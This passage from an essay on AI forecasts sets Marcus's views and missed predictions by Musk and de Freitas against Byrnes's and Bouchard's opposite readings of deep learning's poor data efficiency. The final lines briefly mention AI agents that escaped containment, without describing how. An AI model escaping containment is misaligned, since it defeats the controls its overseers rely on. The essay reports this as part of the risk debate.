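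Marcus never said that solving a famous mathematical problem would convince him that AGI had arrived, so he isn't breaking a promise by denying that it has. In October, after OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the system might be a real step toward AGI, or only a clever use of Lean and artificial data. He said OpenAI had disclosed too little about its methods and failures for anyone to tell. That response was fair, but the charge that he shifts his standards is more accurate about his use of "neurosymbolic", a term so broad that he can count nearly any success as evidence for his view.

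Some defenders have similarly pushed back their dates. Marcus, in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, quotes Musk's forecast from April 2024 that AI smarter than any one person would arrive "probably around the end of next year". In August 2026 Musk made a slightly different forecast, that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level, but again gave the end of the following year as the date. Nando de Freitas of DeepMind wrote in May 2022 that "The Game is Over" and that the remaining work was to make models bigger, safer and more efficient. Developers later added tools, long written reasoning and a great deal of reinforcement learning, so his description of what remained was too simple.

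AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September and scored only one as correct, the prediction of a gold medal at the mathematics olympiad in 2025. Two of the incorrect predictions were that AI would write 90% of code in 2025 and that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site deliberately collects the loudest forecasts, so its 20% success rate is weak evidence about optimists in general. Missing a date is also a different kind of mistake from calling something impossible, since a forecast that comes true two years late still had the direction right.

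The AI Futures Project has reviewed its own claims better than most. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, and it later graded the scenario's forecasts. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue was slightly ahead of the forecast, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, but the scenario had predicted this for June. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted.

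### Opposite lessons for AI risk

People who agree that the gap is real can still disagree about whether it is reassuring. Steven Byrnes finds it a reason to worry more, because he sees the brain as proof that a far more efficient way of learning exists. He guesses that a single consumer graphics card could run AI that matches people in ability and speed, and could even train it from scratch. Byrnes says this guess rests mainly on his estimate of how much computing the brain does, and less on sample efficiency. If he is right, one discovery could make very powerful AI cheap enough for many people to build, and rules that monitor only large data centers would miss it.

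Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, sees deep learning's poor data efficiency as a reason to worry less about AGI. Bouchard lists data efficiency among six basic research problems that must be solved before AI can be general, along with continual learning, in which a system keeps learning after its training ends, and learning from video. Bouchard wrote in 2025 that because nobody knows how to solve these problems, AGI was very unlikely within five to ten years, and its arrival after that was impossible to predict.

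A LessWrong essay called these conclusions "nearly opposite". After Byrnes replied that they sounded compatible to him, the essay was revised to say that the two agree that something fundamental is missing but disagree about risk and timelines. Both could be right that current methods won't be enough, though they differ over how soon someone might find a better one and how much warning there would be. Because basic research is unpredictable, as Bouchard points out, it is hard to be confident that a better method is far away. One reader noted that a prototype could appear at any time and reach the leading models within a year, as reinforcement learning on checkable tasks did in 2025.

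The essay predicts a third outcome, in which methods that use more computing power shrink the gap. That would keep the most capable systems in large data centers, where governments could at least find them.

AI systems can also cause harm without closing the sample-efficiency gap. The agents whose escapes from containment alarmed Aaronson came from the same data-intensive training that the critics had complained about.
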